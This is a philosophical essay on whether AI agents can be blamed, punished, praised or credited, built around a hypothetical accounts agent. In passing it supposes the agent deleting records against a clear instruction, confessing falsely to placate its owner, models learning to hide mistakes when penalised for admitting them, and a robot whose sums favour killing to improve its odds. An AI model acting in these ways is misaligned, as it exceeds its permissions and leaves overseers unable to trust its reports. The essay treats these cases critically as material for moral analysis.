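Semler also recognises that her argument will not persuade those who, like Strawson, put emotions at the centre of responsibility. Her robot might justify its decisions but be unable to take blame to heart. In Shoemaker's terms, it could then be answerable for what it did without being fully accountable. Semler allows for something like this when she says that the robot could deserve praise, even though praising it to make it happy would be out of place. Her case against requiring consciousness is therefore strongest for the kind of responsibility that consists in having reasons and being able to defend them.

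### Companies feel nothing either

People blame tobacco companies, not just the executives who were in charge at the time, for lying about the dangers of smoking. Most people do not think a company has feelings of its own. If companies are nonetheless morally responsible, then Véliz is wrong and something can be responsible without being conscious.

The comparison with companies is not decisive, because companies might not be responsible agents themselves. Blaming a company might be a short way of blaming various people in it. Companies are also full of conscious people, and Semler points out that defenders of a consciousness requirement can appeal to this. She does not base her own argument on companies. Madva suggests that a group's responsibility might depend partly on its members' capacity to feel, in which case a company staffed entirely by zombies could not be responsible in the way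 ordinary companies are. He also mentions philosophers who think groups can have some emotions of their own. If they are right, companies are poor examples of responsibility without feeling.

Suppose the vendor of the accounts agent replaces its staff with software one at a time, until no people are left. The company still makes the same products, reviews complaints by the same procedures and apologises for its mistakes. If its moral responsibility depended only on how it makes decisions, it would be as responsible after the last person left as before. Many people would think something had been lost. Employees can be ashamed of what their company has done, and this sometimes leads them to refuse an order or report a crime. But it is hard to say whether what has been lost is the feeling or the readiness to refuse, and software might be able to refuse. The comparison with companies therefore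 does little to settle the disagreement between Semler and Véliz.

When a company apologises, a customer asks whether the person who signed the letter had the authority to do so, whether the company will pay, and whether it will change how it works, not whether it feels sorry. An apology can therefore be worth having even if the party officially giving it feels nothing. But there are still people at the company who can be held to its apology, and there may be no such people when an AI agent composed the apology overnight.

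### Emotions without feelings?

In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that sophisticated AI systems might be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes such as love, and therefore of moral concern, even if they are not conscious. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the owner may resent her agent. Parents love their newborn babies, but it would be absurd to resent them. Antill's conclusion is also about whether machines deserve moral concern, not whether they deserve blame.

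Someone who agrees with Madva about feeling can still think that machines could be responsible. In this debate, *weak AI* means a system that imitates human behaviour but has no inner life, and *strong AI* means one that behaves like a person and has an inner life. On one middle position, weak AI is always exempt from blame, however convincing its imitation, because it has no will that could be good or ill. Strong AI could be responsible, even though it is made of code, if it had ordinary human emotional capacities. It would have to be able to feel resentment and gratitude, recognise another person's resentment as a demand for better treatment, and respond to that demand.

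This position draws on Hieronymi's reading of Strawson, in which the demands people make of one another suit the capacities that most people have. One might object that weak AI could become so common that its capacities were the ordinary ones. But if the number of small children rose sharply, we would not start to treat them as responsible adults, and there would just be more individuals who were exempt.

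The middle position assumes that an emotion involves an inner feeling. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects a common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they cannot have feelings. Dong An's *Artificial reactive attitudes* (2025) uses a functional account of emotion, which lets AI take part in the exchange of reactive attitudes. Such an account defines an emotion by what it does. Guilt, for example, arises when someone recognises that they have done wrong. It keeps their attention on the harm, moves them to repair it and makes them less likely to do the same again. If a state in the accounts agent did all this, it would count as guilt, whether or not it felt like anything.

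Madva would not accept this. He points out that search engines and news feeds already do some of what emotions do for people, such as narrowing down many options, and that users train them with approval and disapproval. Nobody thinks they therefore deserve heartfelt gratitude or resentment, but these programs do only a small part of what emotions do, and nothing like what guilt does. Whether a state with the *whole* role of guilt would be enough is the same question as in the dispute about zombies. The functional account still has a practical advantage, because the vendor could look for such a state.

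### What would make the apology more than text?

For Strawson, someone who asks for forgiveness admits to an attitude and disowns it. The theories disagree about what more than words an agent needs to do this, but several of them can be tested.

One test, which Semler's robot would have to pass, is whether the apology depends on who was at fault. The vendor could set up three versions of the incident. In the first, the agent deleted the records against a clear instruction. In the second, it deleted them because the software had labelled them as temporary files. In the third, the employee deleted them himself. In each version, an upset owner asks the agent the next morning what it has done. If it confesses to recklessness all three times, it is responding to her distress, and she learns nothing about the deletion from its confession. If it confesses in the first, explains the label in the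 second and points to the employee's log entry in the third, it can at least tell a fault from an excuse.

Another test is how the agent behaves when it isn't apologising. Suppose it deletes the records at four in the morning and has two more hours of work before anyone wakes up. It might stop erasing files, start rebuilding the lost records from invoices and emails, and check each later step more carefully. Something in it would then be serving part of the function of guilt. If it keeps clearing files until six and then writes a contrite message, the message is the only sign of remorse. The agent would also need a way to keep its promises. If nothing from that night carries over to the next job, a promise to be more careful is worthless unless the vendor acts on it.

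If an agent passed both tests, its words would be connected with its conduct and with the truth about what happened. For Semler, that might be most of what an apology needs. On the functional account of emotion, the agent might even be sorry. Madva would still compare it with Zed and doubt that it had apologised, and Véliz would say that it did not understand the harm. On her view, the agent has no idea what distress is, so a sentence such as "I understand how distressing this must be" would be the least defensible part of the message.

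How much this matters depends on what the apology is for. Between close friends, much of an apology's value comes from the other person actually feeling sorry, which is why Zed's friend would want to hear it again. The owner of a small firm mainly needs an accurate account of what went wrong and some assurance that it won't happen again. An unfeeling agent could give her the account and, with the vendor's help, the assurance. She could accept both without forgiving the agent, because forgiving it would presuppose that she had been right to resent it.

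### When nobody can tell

Neither test would show whether the agent is conscious, nor would the agent's own statements. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms can feel. She says she cannot prove that algorithms don't feel, but she cannot prove that rocks don't either. She suspects that feeling may require a biological body, with a heart that beats faster in excitement and skin that gets goose bumps. She accepts that caution may be warranted if machines ever become very similar to us.

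Another proposal is to apply a rule from research on octopuses, which are intelligent but very unlike people. Under this rule, we should attribute a humanlike capacity to a machine only when we cannot explain its behaviour in any other way. This standard is extremely hard for a language model to meet, because it learned from a vast amount of human writing, including countless apologies, so there is nearly always another explanation for its expressions of remorse. The rule protects people from being fooled, but it might also lead them to conclude that a machine has no feelings when it does.

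We have good grounds for thinking that a neighbour feels sorry when she says so, even though we can't observe her feelings directly, because she has the same kind of brain and body as we do and grew up much as we did. We have no such grounds in the case of the agent.

If Semler is right, the owner can ignore whether the agent is conscious and investigate what it understands and responds to. If Véliz or Madva is right, she may never find out whether it is a responsible agent. Doubt about whether it can be at fault is a reason not to blame it, and it would be strange for her to resent it in proportion to the probability that it can. Similarly, if she thought there was a one-in-five chance that an employee had stolen from the till, she would not resent him a fifth as much as a known thief. She would look for evidence and not accuse him until she found some.

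People who worry that a machine might be conscious usually want others to treat it more carefully, in case it can suffer. This is compatible with exempting it from blame, even though exemption treats it as less than a full member of the moral community. Someone who is unsure whether the machine can feel has a reason not to be cruel to it, in case it can, and, if responsibility requires feeling, a reason not to blame it, in case it can't.

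The owner loses little by not blaming the agent, because her complaints against the vendor and the employee do not depend on what the agent feels. The vendor can influence how the agent talks, so as long as nobody can tell whether the agent can feel sorry, the vendor could have it report the error plainly, without expressing remorse.

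## What would blaming or punishing a machine achieve?

The owner may doubt that her agent can deserve blame and still wonder whether telling it off would do any good. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, think that it could. They are two of the three philosophers who argued that a ruthless self-driving taxi can be blameworthy, but here they leave that question open. They ask what blaming people achieves, and how much of this blaming a machine would achieve too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

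1. Blaming people serves several valuable functions.
2. If blame would still serve enough of these functions when we aimed it at some other kind of thing, we have a reason to blame things of that kind.
3. Blaming AI systems would serve enough of them.
4. So we have a reason to blame AI systems.

A reason of this sort counts in favour of doing something, but stronger reasons may outweigh it, as a child's fever may outweigh a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Altehenger and Menges also use "blame" very broadly, to cover open anger, silent resentment and even a calm decision to unfriend someone online. The more responses count as blame, the easier it is to find a useful one, so it matters which kind of blame serves each function.

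### Correcting the machine

Some people value blame because it makes the guilty suffer as they deserve. Altehenger and Menges set this function aside because they do not believe that anyone's suffering is good in itself, and they doubt that blame could make an AI system suffer or harm it in any other way. They accept that machines may have desires, but see little reason to think that blame would frustrate those desires.

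Their last point is less certain for current language models, which companies train partly on people's approval. If the reward theory of desire is right, such a model might want approval much as Louis wants people to smile at him, and an angry message would frustrate that desire. But if the frustration caused no suffering, it would hardly satisfy someone who wanted the guilty to suffer.

Blame can also change how its target behaves. Altehenger and Menges described two ways this could work with a machine. In one, the system passes people's complaints to a human supervisor, who decides whether to alter its priorities. In the other, the system first learns from many examples of blame and then uses new complaints to correct itself. They expected machines of the second kind to exist eventually. They thought a machine could be a better target than a person, who may accept that he was wrong but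 repeat the act out of weakness, or respond by blaming somebody else.

A current agent can do part of this. If the owner writes "You should have asked before deleting anything", the agent can take account of her message for the rest of the conversation and will probably ask next time. But the message doesn't change the model's weights, so the correction doesn't reach other customers' agents, and it is lost when the conversation ends unless the product saves a note for later copies to read.

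Retraining changes the model itself. In a simple case, developers run the model on practice tasks and score each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the model deletes files without asking in 20 of 100 practice runs. If those runs score −1 and the others +1, the algorithm makes such deletions less likely, and after enough rounds they might occur in 1 of 100 runs.

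The owner's complaint may persuade the vendor to retrain the agent, but a calm error report could do the same. Retraining is also less dependable than Altehenger and Menges suggest when they say that a system will adapt its behaviour once it has learned. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to code. A vendor that trains its agent to stop deleting files would therefore have to check what else had changed.

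A penalty in training resembles blame, since it follows bad behaviour and makes it less likely. But developers choose penalties for their effects on the agent, not because the agent deserves them. A misleading label such as "temporary files" would excuse a human bookkeeper for deleting needed files. Developers might still penalise an agent for the same mistake, because they want it to look inside a file before deleting it, whatever the label. They might also drop a penalty that seemed deserved. For instance, lowering an agent's score whenever it admits a mistake could teach it to hide its mistakes.

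Stedtler and Leventi note that many followers of Strawson think blame expresses a demand to the person blamed. Someone who accepts the demand sees that he did wrong and changes for that reason. A training algorithm, by contrast, adjusts a model's weights whether or not the model represents anything as wrong, so a penalty in training is normally a form of adjustment. On Altehenger and Menges's broad definition of blame, a human rater who gives a low score in disgust may also be blaming the model, but a program that automatically subtracts a point is not.

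Criticism in conversation is closer to blame, because the agent has to register what the owner objects to before it can respond. Its effects also usually do not last as long as those of the other method. To prevent another deletion, the owner should restrict the agent's permissions and report the fault to the vendor, and it makes little difference whether she is angry.

### Blame that other people hear

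When a woman blames her friend for a mean joke about her, the friend can explain herself, learn how the joke sounded and ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges doubted that the AI systems of 2024 could take part in such a conversation, because even ChatGPT could not explain or justify how it reached its decisions. Agents now produce fuller explanations, but experiments on models' stated reasoning show that these explanations can be false. An agent that confesses to everything is also poorly suited to such a conversation, because the accused should be able to correct an accuser's factual mistakes.

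Altehenger and Menges also argue that blame can be useful even when its target cannot respond. People still discuss what long-dead American slaveholders and German Nazis did, and this helps them recognise moral reasons and avoid similar wrongs. Pedestrians could likewise discuss a self-driving car that prioritises a quick journey for its passengers over pedestrian safety, and learn something about what people owe one another on the road.

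Blame can also be a protest, which puts on record that nobody should treat a person this way. People protest even against dictators who will never hear of it. Blame can also signal to bystanders what the blamer stands for. In an example from Altehenger and Menges, a robot waiter serves white customers before everyone else. A diner who objects aloud shows the neglected customers that she is on their side, even if the robot understands nothing.

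Protest, signalling and conversation among bystanders all work with current systems, because they require only that the machine behave objectionably. For the same reason, they are weak grounds for blaming the machine. Residents can protest against a dam, and argue about the values that led to it, without blaming the dam itself. The slaveholders are silent, but they were people who did wrong, and the discussion is about their wrongdoing. Pedestrians discussing the car's priorities can criticise the engineers who chose them or the company that approved them. The diner could support the other customers just as well by saying that the restaurant should not use such a machine.

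Altehenger and Menges thus make a good case for condemning what machines do, but a weaker one for condemning the machines themselves. They could reply that the diner may not know who is responsible and that only the robot is in front of her. This is a fair point about the first few seconds, when scolding the robot may be the quickest way to show support.

Bystanders may also learn less than usual from this signal when the target is a machine. Altehenger and Menges say that blame is informative because people blame almost automatically and find it hard to fake. A man who rebukes a colleague for a racist joke also risks an argument and perhaps a friendship, but he would risk very little by rebuking a robot.

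Altehenger and Menges take their last function of blame, managing relationships, from Scanlon's account, on which people revise their attitudes to someone who has damaged a relationship. They borrow an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, whose butler, Stevens, believes he must take the utmost care over the staff plan. If he drew it up carelessly, his employer might give the job to someone else. If an AI system replaced Stevens and began to neglect the staff plan in order to search for bargains online, the household would stop relying on it and order another. Altehenger and Menges count the household's response as blame, along with a donor's decision to give less to a charity after one of its activists injured spectators at a football match.

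An owner can blame a current agent in this way by withdrawing its access to her records, checking its work every morning or cancelling her subscription. But people also stop relying on a ladder after a rung breaks. Altehenger and Menges could answer that the agent, unlike a ladder, makes decisions and regularly follows standards, which on Scanlon's account is enough to make it a party to a relationship. This still doesn't show how blaming the agent differs from managing it. Someone who took Strawson's objective stance towards the agent would take the same precautions without bearing it a grudge. If those precautions count as blame, much of the disagreement over blaming machines is about what the word "blame" means.

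### Is it irrational or wrong to blame a machine?

Altehenger and Menges think people can sometimes have good reason to blame a machine even if it is not blameworthy. Blaming an innocent person is unfair largely because blame hurts, and they doubt that it hurts machines. In *Robots to Blame?* (2020), Babushkina argues that blaming robots is wrong in itself and does not meet the rational requirements for blame or for related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. She wants to preserve moral practices that people can rationally justify as robots take over roles that only persons used to fill.

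The list of functions does not answer her first claim, because a response can do good and still rest on a mistake. A man's fear of a harmless spider may drive him out of a room just before the ceiling falls in, but he is still mistaken about the spider. If the agent has no will, resenting it is the same kind of mistake, however much good the resentment does. This applies only when blaming something involves attributing ill will or indifference to it, so the owner can cancel her subscription without making the mistake.

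It is harder to see why blaming a robot would be wrong *in itself*. If nothing can harm the robot, blame does not seem to wrong it. Blaming it might wrong other people, for example by helping a negligent company escape criticism, but then it would be wrong because of its effects. Someone might argue that blame treats its target as a member of the moral community, and that giving a machine this standing demeans the people who really have it. That is a reason for courts and newspapers to be careful about whom they accuse, but it seems excessive as an objection to someone swearing at her software when she is alone.

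### When nobody deserves punishment

Blame is sometimes not enough for people, and they want someone punished. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argued that robots will increasingly frustrate this wish. Strict liability and insurance can provide money for victims when nobody is at fault, but they cannot provide a guilty person. He set out the problem in six steps:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment for it, and many philosophers think they are right to.
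2. As robots do more, they will cause more serious harm.
3. So people will want to punish the robots, or the people who make and program them.
4. Often none of these will deserve it.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the growing use of robots will open retribution gaps.

Danaher supported the first step with research on how people treat one another. All known societies practise punishment, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's rules even when they lose something by doing so. People, including some who say they favour deterrence, also tend to fit the punishment to the offender's guilt. For the fourth step, he argued that robots probably lack the states of mind that guilt requires, and that the makers of a learning machine may neither intend a harm nor recklessly risk it. Even where the makers deserve some blame,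 he thought it would be too little to match a death and would be spread across a large team.

The gap Danaher described is a mismatch between the punishment people want and what anybody deserves. He recognised that someone who believes only the guilty should suffer has no grounds for complaint, since no guilty person goes free. But he thought the mismatch could have bad effects even if no injustice had occurred.

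One objection is that people might be happy to punish the machine. In the British comedy *Fawlty Towers*, the hotel owner Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher replied that people who found satisfaction this way would be tricking themselves, and that manufacturers would have a motive to encourage them. He cited studies in which people held a robot less responsible if it explained what it was doing or looked less human. A company that wanted people to blame its product would therefore have some reason to make it humanlike and uncommunicative.

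Another suggestion is to treat a company's senior managers like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. Danaher thought this might work, especially if the rule was clear in advance, but that it could punish people who did not deserve it. His example was Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Danaher also worried that too strict a rule could delay machines that save lives, such as safer cars.

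In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that the wish to punish should carry little weight. He relies on an evolutionary argument by the philosopher Wiegman. When people are angry, punishing an offender seems worthwhile whatever the consequences. On Wiegman's account, humans evolved this anger because punishment had useful results, such as deterring attackers and sustaining cooperation. They would have evolved it whether or not punishment had any value apart from those results, so the feeling that it has such value is not evidence that it does.

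The argument does not show that retribution is wrong, and Kraaijeveld accepts that other arguments might justify it. It also casts the same doubt on people's anger at human criminals. A defender of retribution could reply that evolution also shaped people's conviction that pain is bad, and few would abandon that conviction because of its origin. But Kraaijeveld does not need this contested argument in the cases that concern him, because if nobody deserves punishment for what a robot did, even a firm believer in retribution should agree that nobody should be punished.

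He thinks that people are responsible for controlling this impulse, as they are for controlling unconscious prejudices. Psychologists have found that people can change automatic reactions by rehearsing an "if–then" plan. Kraaijeveld suggests roughly this one: if I hear that a robot has done harm and cannot find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is not the right response. But it is hard to know when to apply the plan. On the morning after the deletion, the owner does not yet know whether the vendor was careless. If she suppresses her anger too soon, she may drop a justified complaint.

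### Could anyone punish a machine?

Engineers might close the gap by building machines that people can properly punish. Sparrow, who held that punishment requires suffering, considered docking a robot's wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. He thought such measures might satisfy a desire for revenge, but that a victim's grieving relatives would not be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears. Under his demanding test, a machine can be punished only if, on learning that we had punished the wrong one, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

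In Sparrow's view, a machine that passed this test would be a moral person, so its loss in battle would be as serious as the death of a soldier. Armies want robots so that they can fight without risking soldiers' lives, but a machine fit for punishment would be too important to treat as expendable.

The philosopher Zac Cogley tries to avoid this dilemma in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient. He argues that robots working among people will sometimes make mistakes and need to learn from criticism, so engineers should give them what he calls *machine guilt*. This is an internal state that represents an act as wrong, represents how serious it was, and makes the robot revise its judgement of similar acts. The robot would not have to feel anything. Cogley thinks a robot with this capacity would deserve blame for its mistakes in the work it was trained for, although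 he admits such robots are a long way off.

Cogley concedes that a response that harms nobody may not strictly be punishment, so he writes *punishment\** for disabling or destroying a robot to condemn what it did. People punish one another to deter crimes, restore trust, express condemnation and teach offenders to behave better. He argues that if an offender's suffering is only a means to these ends, robots have the advantage that they can serve the same ends without suffering. If people just want to see wrongdoers in pain, he thinks this counts against the desire rather than the robots.

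But a robot learns nothing from its own destruction. Other robots might learn from it, if engineers designed them to, but the engineers could teach them the same lesson without destroying anything. Cogley himself asks why a robot should need punishment\* when people could tell it that it had done wrong and have it revise its judgements at once. Punishment\* would then be unnecessary for improving the robot, and Cogley answers that the need for it depends on how committed people are to a practice that looks like human punishment.

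That leaves condemnation as a possible purpose. Cogley thinks that an army which punishes\* a robot for a war crime shows its enemies that it takes their lives seriously. This is hard to believe if the army can replace the robot within a week. The surrendering soldiers' relatives would have better evidence of respect if the army published an investigation, paid compensation and dismissed the officer who approved a badly tested weapon.

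Punishment can stop offenders from doing more harm, reform them, deter them, or make them suffer as they deserve. People can stop a robot by switching it off and reform it by retraining it. In *Punishing Robots*, Maciej Zając argues that they can also deter it, without causing any suffering, by threatening to frustrate its goals. His argument does not depend on machine guilt.

In his example, a robot has to clear a house of armed opponents, and its goal is for human reviewers to declare the mission a success. Its orders specify a 90 per cent chance that the reviewers will declare the mission a failure if it kills an unarmed person. Killing an unarmed person therefore leaves it with at most a 10 per cent chance of success. If it has a 60 per cent chance of success without killing that person, it will spare them.

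One weakness is that the same sums can favour killing an unarmed person when the mission is going badly. If the robot's chance of success has fallen to 5 per cent, the killing might raise it to 10. Zając notices a similar problem with orders that allow up to three civilian deaths. A robot that has cleared all but the last room without killing a civilian could throw grenades into that room and still succeed. He concludes that people should be able to change a robot's orders as events unfold.

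The only function of punishment he cannot reproduce is retribution, and he doubts that it matters enough to rule out weapons that might save lives. States have often granted war criminals immunity in return for peace. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are unacceptable *because* nobody can punish them. But people can switch off, retrain and redirect a machine without calling it punishment. The vendor of the accounts agent could disable it, retrain it and instruct it to treat any unapproved deletion as a failure of the whole job, all as ordinary maintenance.

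### What blaming machines might cost

If people blame machines, they may pay less attention to the humans at fault. Altehenger and Menges accept that this will sometimes be a good enough reason to blame only the designer or the company. They add that in some cases no human is to blame, and that in others people need to respond to the machine immediately while the human at fault is out of reach.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry. People who delegate to machines or share decisions with them are sometimes blamed less, although the results are mixed. Some mock jurors who had assigned fault to an AI system shifted that fault to the victim after learning that the system could not bear it. But these studies did not test whether *expressing* anger at a machine makes people less inclined to pursue its maker. The owner can easily reduce the risk by naming the vendor whenever she complains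 about the agent.

People's anger could also do harm if it has no proper target. Danaher feared that people would look for scapegoats, lose faith in the law or take revenge themselves. He also predicted that more people would listen to opponents of retribution. There is good evidence that people want wrongdoers punished, but Danaher was predicting how they would react when a robot causes harm and nobody can properly be punished for it.

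The closest thing to a real example comes from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. In a city near Phoenix, people threw rocks at self-driving vans, slashed their tyres, and drove in front of them and braked hard. The vans belonged to another company, Waymo, and were a different model from the car that killed her. Kraaijeveld calls the case suggestive but admits that nobody can be certain the attackers wanted retribution. They may simply have objected to companies testing vehicles on their streets.

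Even if the attackers wanted retribution, it is unclear whether the case counts for or against blaming machines. Shouting at a car may stop someone from wanting to slash its tyres, or it may make them angrier. People would have something better to do with their anger if a public investigation explained why Herzberg died and who could have prevented it.

Lastly, people could carry habits formed with machines into their dealings with one another. A man who insults his software all day might become harsher with his staff. Stedtler and Leventi argue that when robots make errors in roles that people associate with a particular social group, people may come to expect members of that group to apologise and put things right, and may blame them disproportionately if they do not. Groups that are already disadvantaged are most at risk.

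This drawback has the least evidence of the three. Stedtler and Leventi argue for the effect but have not measured it, and people might keep how they treat machines separate from how they treat other people, as most do when they swear at a printer. Researchers could test this by asking one group of office workers to scold a faulty AI assistant for a month and another to file neutral error reports about it, then comparing how the two groups treat a new human assistant who makes the same mistakes.

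## Can a machine earn praise, gratitude or credit?

Suppose that on another night the accounts agent detects that a supplier has billed the firm twice for one delivery, and drafts a letter asking for the $4,000 back. In the morning the owner finds the letter, with a cheerful note saying the agent was glad to help. She types "Thank you, brilliant work" without considering whom she is thanking.

Philosophers have written much more about blaming machines than about praising them, and the two may have different conditions. People may reasonably require less before giving praise, because misplaced praise seldom hurts the recipient, while misplaced blame can hurt an innocent person. Susan Wolf argued in 1980 that people deserve blame only if they could have acted otherwise, but can deserve praise for a good act even if they could not have. A woman who finds it impossible to walk past a drowning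 child is no less admirable for that. If Wolf is right, the fact that training made the agent certain to report the double billing doesn't make it less praiseworthy, provided that it acted for the right reasons.

### What "brilliant work" might mean

The owner's message could express admiration for a performance, credit for an achievement, praise of a character or gratitude for a kindness. Admiration requires the least, since people also admire waterfalls. She can admire how quickly the agent compared six hundred invoices without supposing that it has a mind.

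*Aesthetic Reactive Attitudes and Artistic Responsibility* (Kubala, 2025) distinguishes admiring an artist's skill from holding a reactive attitude towards the artist. On the Strawsonian approach Kubala develops, reactive attitudes towards artists respond to their aesthetic judgement, including their sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Whether a pianist plays all the right notes of a Chopin étude does not in itself reveal any attitude. Kubala accepts that people also credit artists for physical skill, and concludes that Strawson's approach is incomplete. A mechanical piano that never misses a note may impress listeners, but its playing expresses no attitude for them to respond to in Strawson's sense.

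To credit the agent with an achievement, the owner has to think the result came from its abilities and not from luck. The agent would deserve no credit if it had flagged invoices at random and one happened to be a duplicate. If it compared dates, amounts and order numbers, it deserves some, though perhaps only as much as a calculator deserves for a correct sum.

Praising the accounts agent's character requires more than good results, because a bad character can produce those too. Borchert and Dewey's *In Praise of Animals* discusses theories on which an agent is praiseworthy for an act if it acts for the reasons that make the act right. The vendor could test the accounts agent by reversing the mistake, so that the firm has charged a customer twice. If the agent reports that as well, it may be responding to the fact that the money belongs to someone else. If it doesn't, it was only protecting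 the firm's balance and shouldn't be called honest.

Borchert and Dewey argue that theories of this kind make some animals' actions praiseworthy. Adding a condition to exclude animals, such as requiring an agent to know that its act is right, risks excluding some people too. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong, and many readers think he deserves praise. But Borchert and Dewey recognise that someone who finds praise for animals absurd might reject the theories instead.

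Gratitude depends most directly on good will. The owner can be grateful *that* the error came to light, as a farmer is grateful that it rained. To be grateful *to* the agent, on Strawson's account, she has to think that it meant her some good. This doesn't require a sacrifice, since a stranger who tells me I have dropped a glove loses only a second but does it for my sake. The agent's note implies that it also acted for the owner's sake, but she has no more reason to rely on the note than on the apology for the deleted records.

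### The praiseworthy guide dog

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, used guide dogs to challenge the view that robots are simply tools. He argued that domesticated dogs are a technology in a broad sense, because people have bred them for human purposes. When a guide dog helps a blind person, people praise the dog as well as the trainer's skill. Sullins thought they were right to praise the dog, and that a good guide dog is "morally praiseworthy in itself".

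Sullins offered two grounds for this. The less controversial one is that things that perform their function well have a moral value equal to that of the actions they facilitate. This shows that the dog is valuable, but not that it deserves praise, since a white cane also helps its owner cross the road and people don't praise the cane. The other ground is that animals have wants and a welfare of their own, and enough autonomy to have moral rights and possibly "some meagre moral responsibilities". That does distinguish the dog from the cane. Guide dogs also learn to refuse a command to walk forward when a car is coming, so they respond to danger as well as to orders. On the theories that Borchert and Dewey discuss, a dog that refuses in order to protect its owner is a better candidate for praise than one that refuses only to get a treat.

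Sullins admitted that no robot of his day or the near future was as cognitively robust as a guide dog, but he thought that some already had more in common with the dog than with a hammer. He would count a robot as a moral agent if it acted outside anyone's direct control and people could make sense of its behaviour only by attributing to it both an intention to do good or harm and a responsibility to someone else. The robot need only appear to have intentions and beliefs. This weakens the analogy, since the dog's real wants made it a better candidate for praise than a cane.

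Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, accepts that a dog can share moral responsibility with the people around it, but denies that a robot could. A dog has tendencies before anyone trains it, whereas people engineer a machine's behaviour from the start. One might object that breeders shaped the dog's tendencies, and that a machine that learns is more like a trained animal than a programmed device. Balogh answers that breeders and trainers work with biological material they did not create, while a machine's designers decide even how it learns.

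That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should decide who deserves praise. A labrador did not choose its placid temperament, and a woman whose parents raised her to be kind is still kind. Altehenger and colleagues made the same point about Travis, the taxi driver whose ruthlessness may come from a terrible childhood. Balogh's objection is a better reason to share the praise with the designers than to deny the machine any, though designers do not always produce the particular success that people want to praise.

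### Where does the credit go?

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, recall that Lee Sedol retired from Go three years after losing to AlphaGo, saying there was no point in continuing when he could no longer compete with the machines. They argue that automation threatens people's opportunities to achieve things through their work, and so threatens one of the things that make work meaningful.

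Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by four variables: the value of the result, how much the result came from the agent's own actions rather than luck, what the agent committed to it, and whether the commitment was voluntary. A lottery winner, for example, bought a ticket but hardly *achieved* her wealth, because it came mostly from luck. Commitment often involves effort, but it doesn't have to. A professional marathon runner may struggle less during a race than an amateur, but has spent years training for it. They also allow that if Mozart composed an opera with little effort, it may be no less of an achievement.

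Machines can weaken people's claim to credit for what their work produces. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may run all day, but he has lost the part of the job that called for independence and creativity. Someone who maintains the machines keeps production going, as a road crew makes a concert possible, but has a less direct part in what the customers value. People who direct the machines fare better, but they can also lose credit. AlphaGo's programmers built and supervised it, yet Danaher and Nyholm deny that the programmers were responsible in any meaningful sense for its successful moves. The result is an *achievement gap*, the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap.

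AlphaGo might fill the gap if it deserved the credit itself. It won through strong play rather than luck, which counts in its favour. But it gave up nothing to practise, and it could not have decided to take up chess instead. Danaher and Nyholm weigh the variables together, so these failings are not automatically decisive. But they care about achievement because it helps to make a person's life meaningful, and AlphaGo has no career that its victories could make worthwhile. People can credit it with the moves in the limited sense that they credit a calculator with a sum, but that does not replace what Lee lost.

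Automation can also make new achievements possible. If the accounts agent checks the invoices, the employee may have time to work out why the firm loses money every spring, which is harder and more valuable. Danaher and Nyholm give good reasons to expect achievement gaps in particular jobs. It is less clear that people will achieve less overall, because that depends on how they use the time they save and on who gets the interesting work.

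People who use AI may also deserve more blame for a bad result than credit for a good one. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that recklessness or negligence is enough to make someone responsible for a bad outcome, but that deserving credit for a good one takes something more, such as effort or talent. Suppose the employee asks a language model to write a guide to the firm's refund policy. He deserves little credit if customers find it clear, because he typed only one sentence. But if he publishes it without reading it and it includes refunds that the firm does not give, he deserves as much blame as if he had carelessly written it himself.

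The argument depends on how people use the machine. If the employee had written twelve drafts and asked the model to criticise each one, he would have earned most of the credit for the result. The argument also concerns only the user, and does not show that the credit he loses goes to the model. Some of that credit may belong to the engineers, or to the people whose writing the model learned from.

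### Do people give credit this way?

Some of the same researchers tested part of the idea in an experiment published in December 2024, with participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave people more credit for beneficial results produced with a personalised language model than with a standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful results, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. This fits the asymmetry, if participants thought that the user contributed more to a personalised model's output. But British participants blamed people more for harm if those people had used either kind of model than if they had used none, so using AI may sometimes increase blame.

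The puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues fits the asymmetry less well. Participants who relied on an algorithm got no less credit after a success and, if anything, were blamed somewhat less after a failure. But they had openly delegated a simple task, whereas someone who uses AI to write a guide may appear to be claiming the AI's work as his own.

These experiments measured credit for people. Some evidence suggests that people will also credit a social robot for its contributions to a collaborative task, but crediting a contribution is less personal than praising good character. To compare praise for humans and robots directly, researchers could reverse the story of Jarvis, the farm manager, so that the new fertiliser cleans the groundwater, and again vary who Jarvis is and what Jarvis knows. If knowledge raised praise for the human but not for the robot, people would be treating the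 robot as able to be at fault but not to mean well.

### Can a machine be an author?

Scientific journals have had to decide whether to credit AI as an author. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. It also asks authors to disclose how they used AI, so readers can learn what a model contributed even though it isn't listed as an author.

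The committee expects an author to have made a substantial contribution, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. It does not deny that a chatbot can contribute. A language model could do much of the research and writing, but it cannot agree to answer a reader who finds an error two years later.

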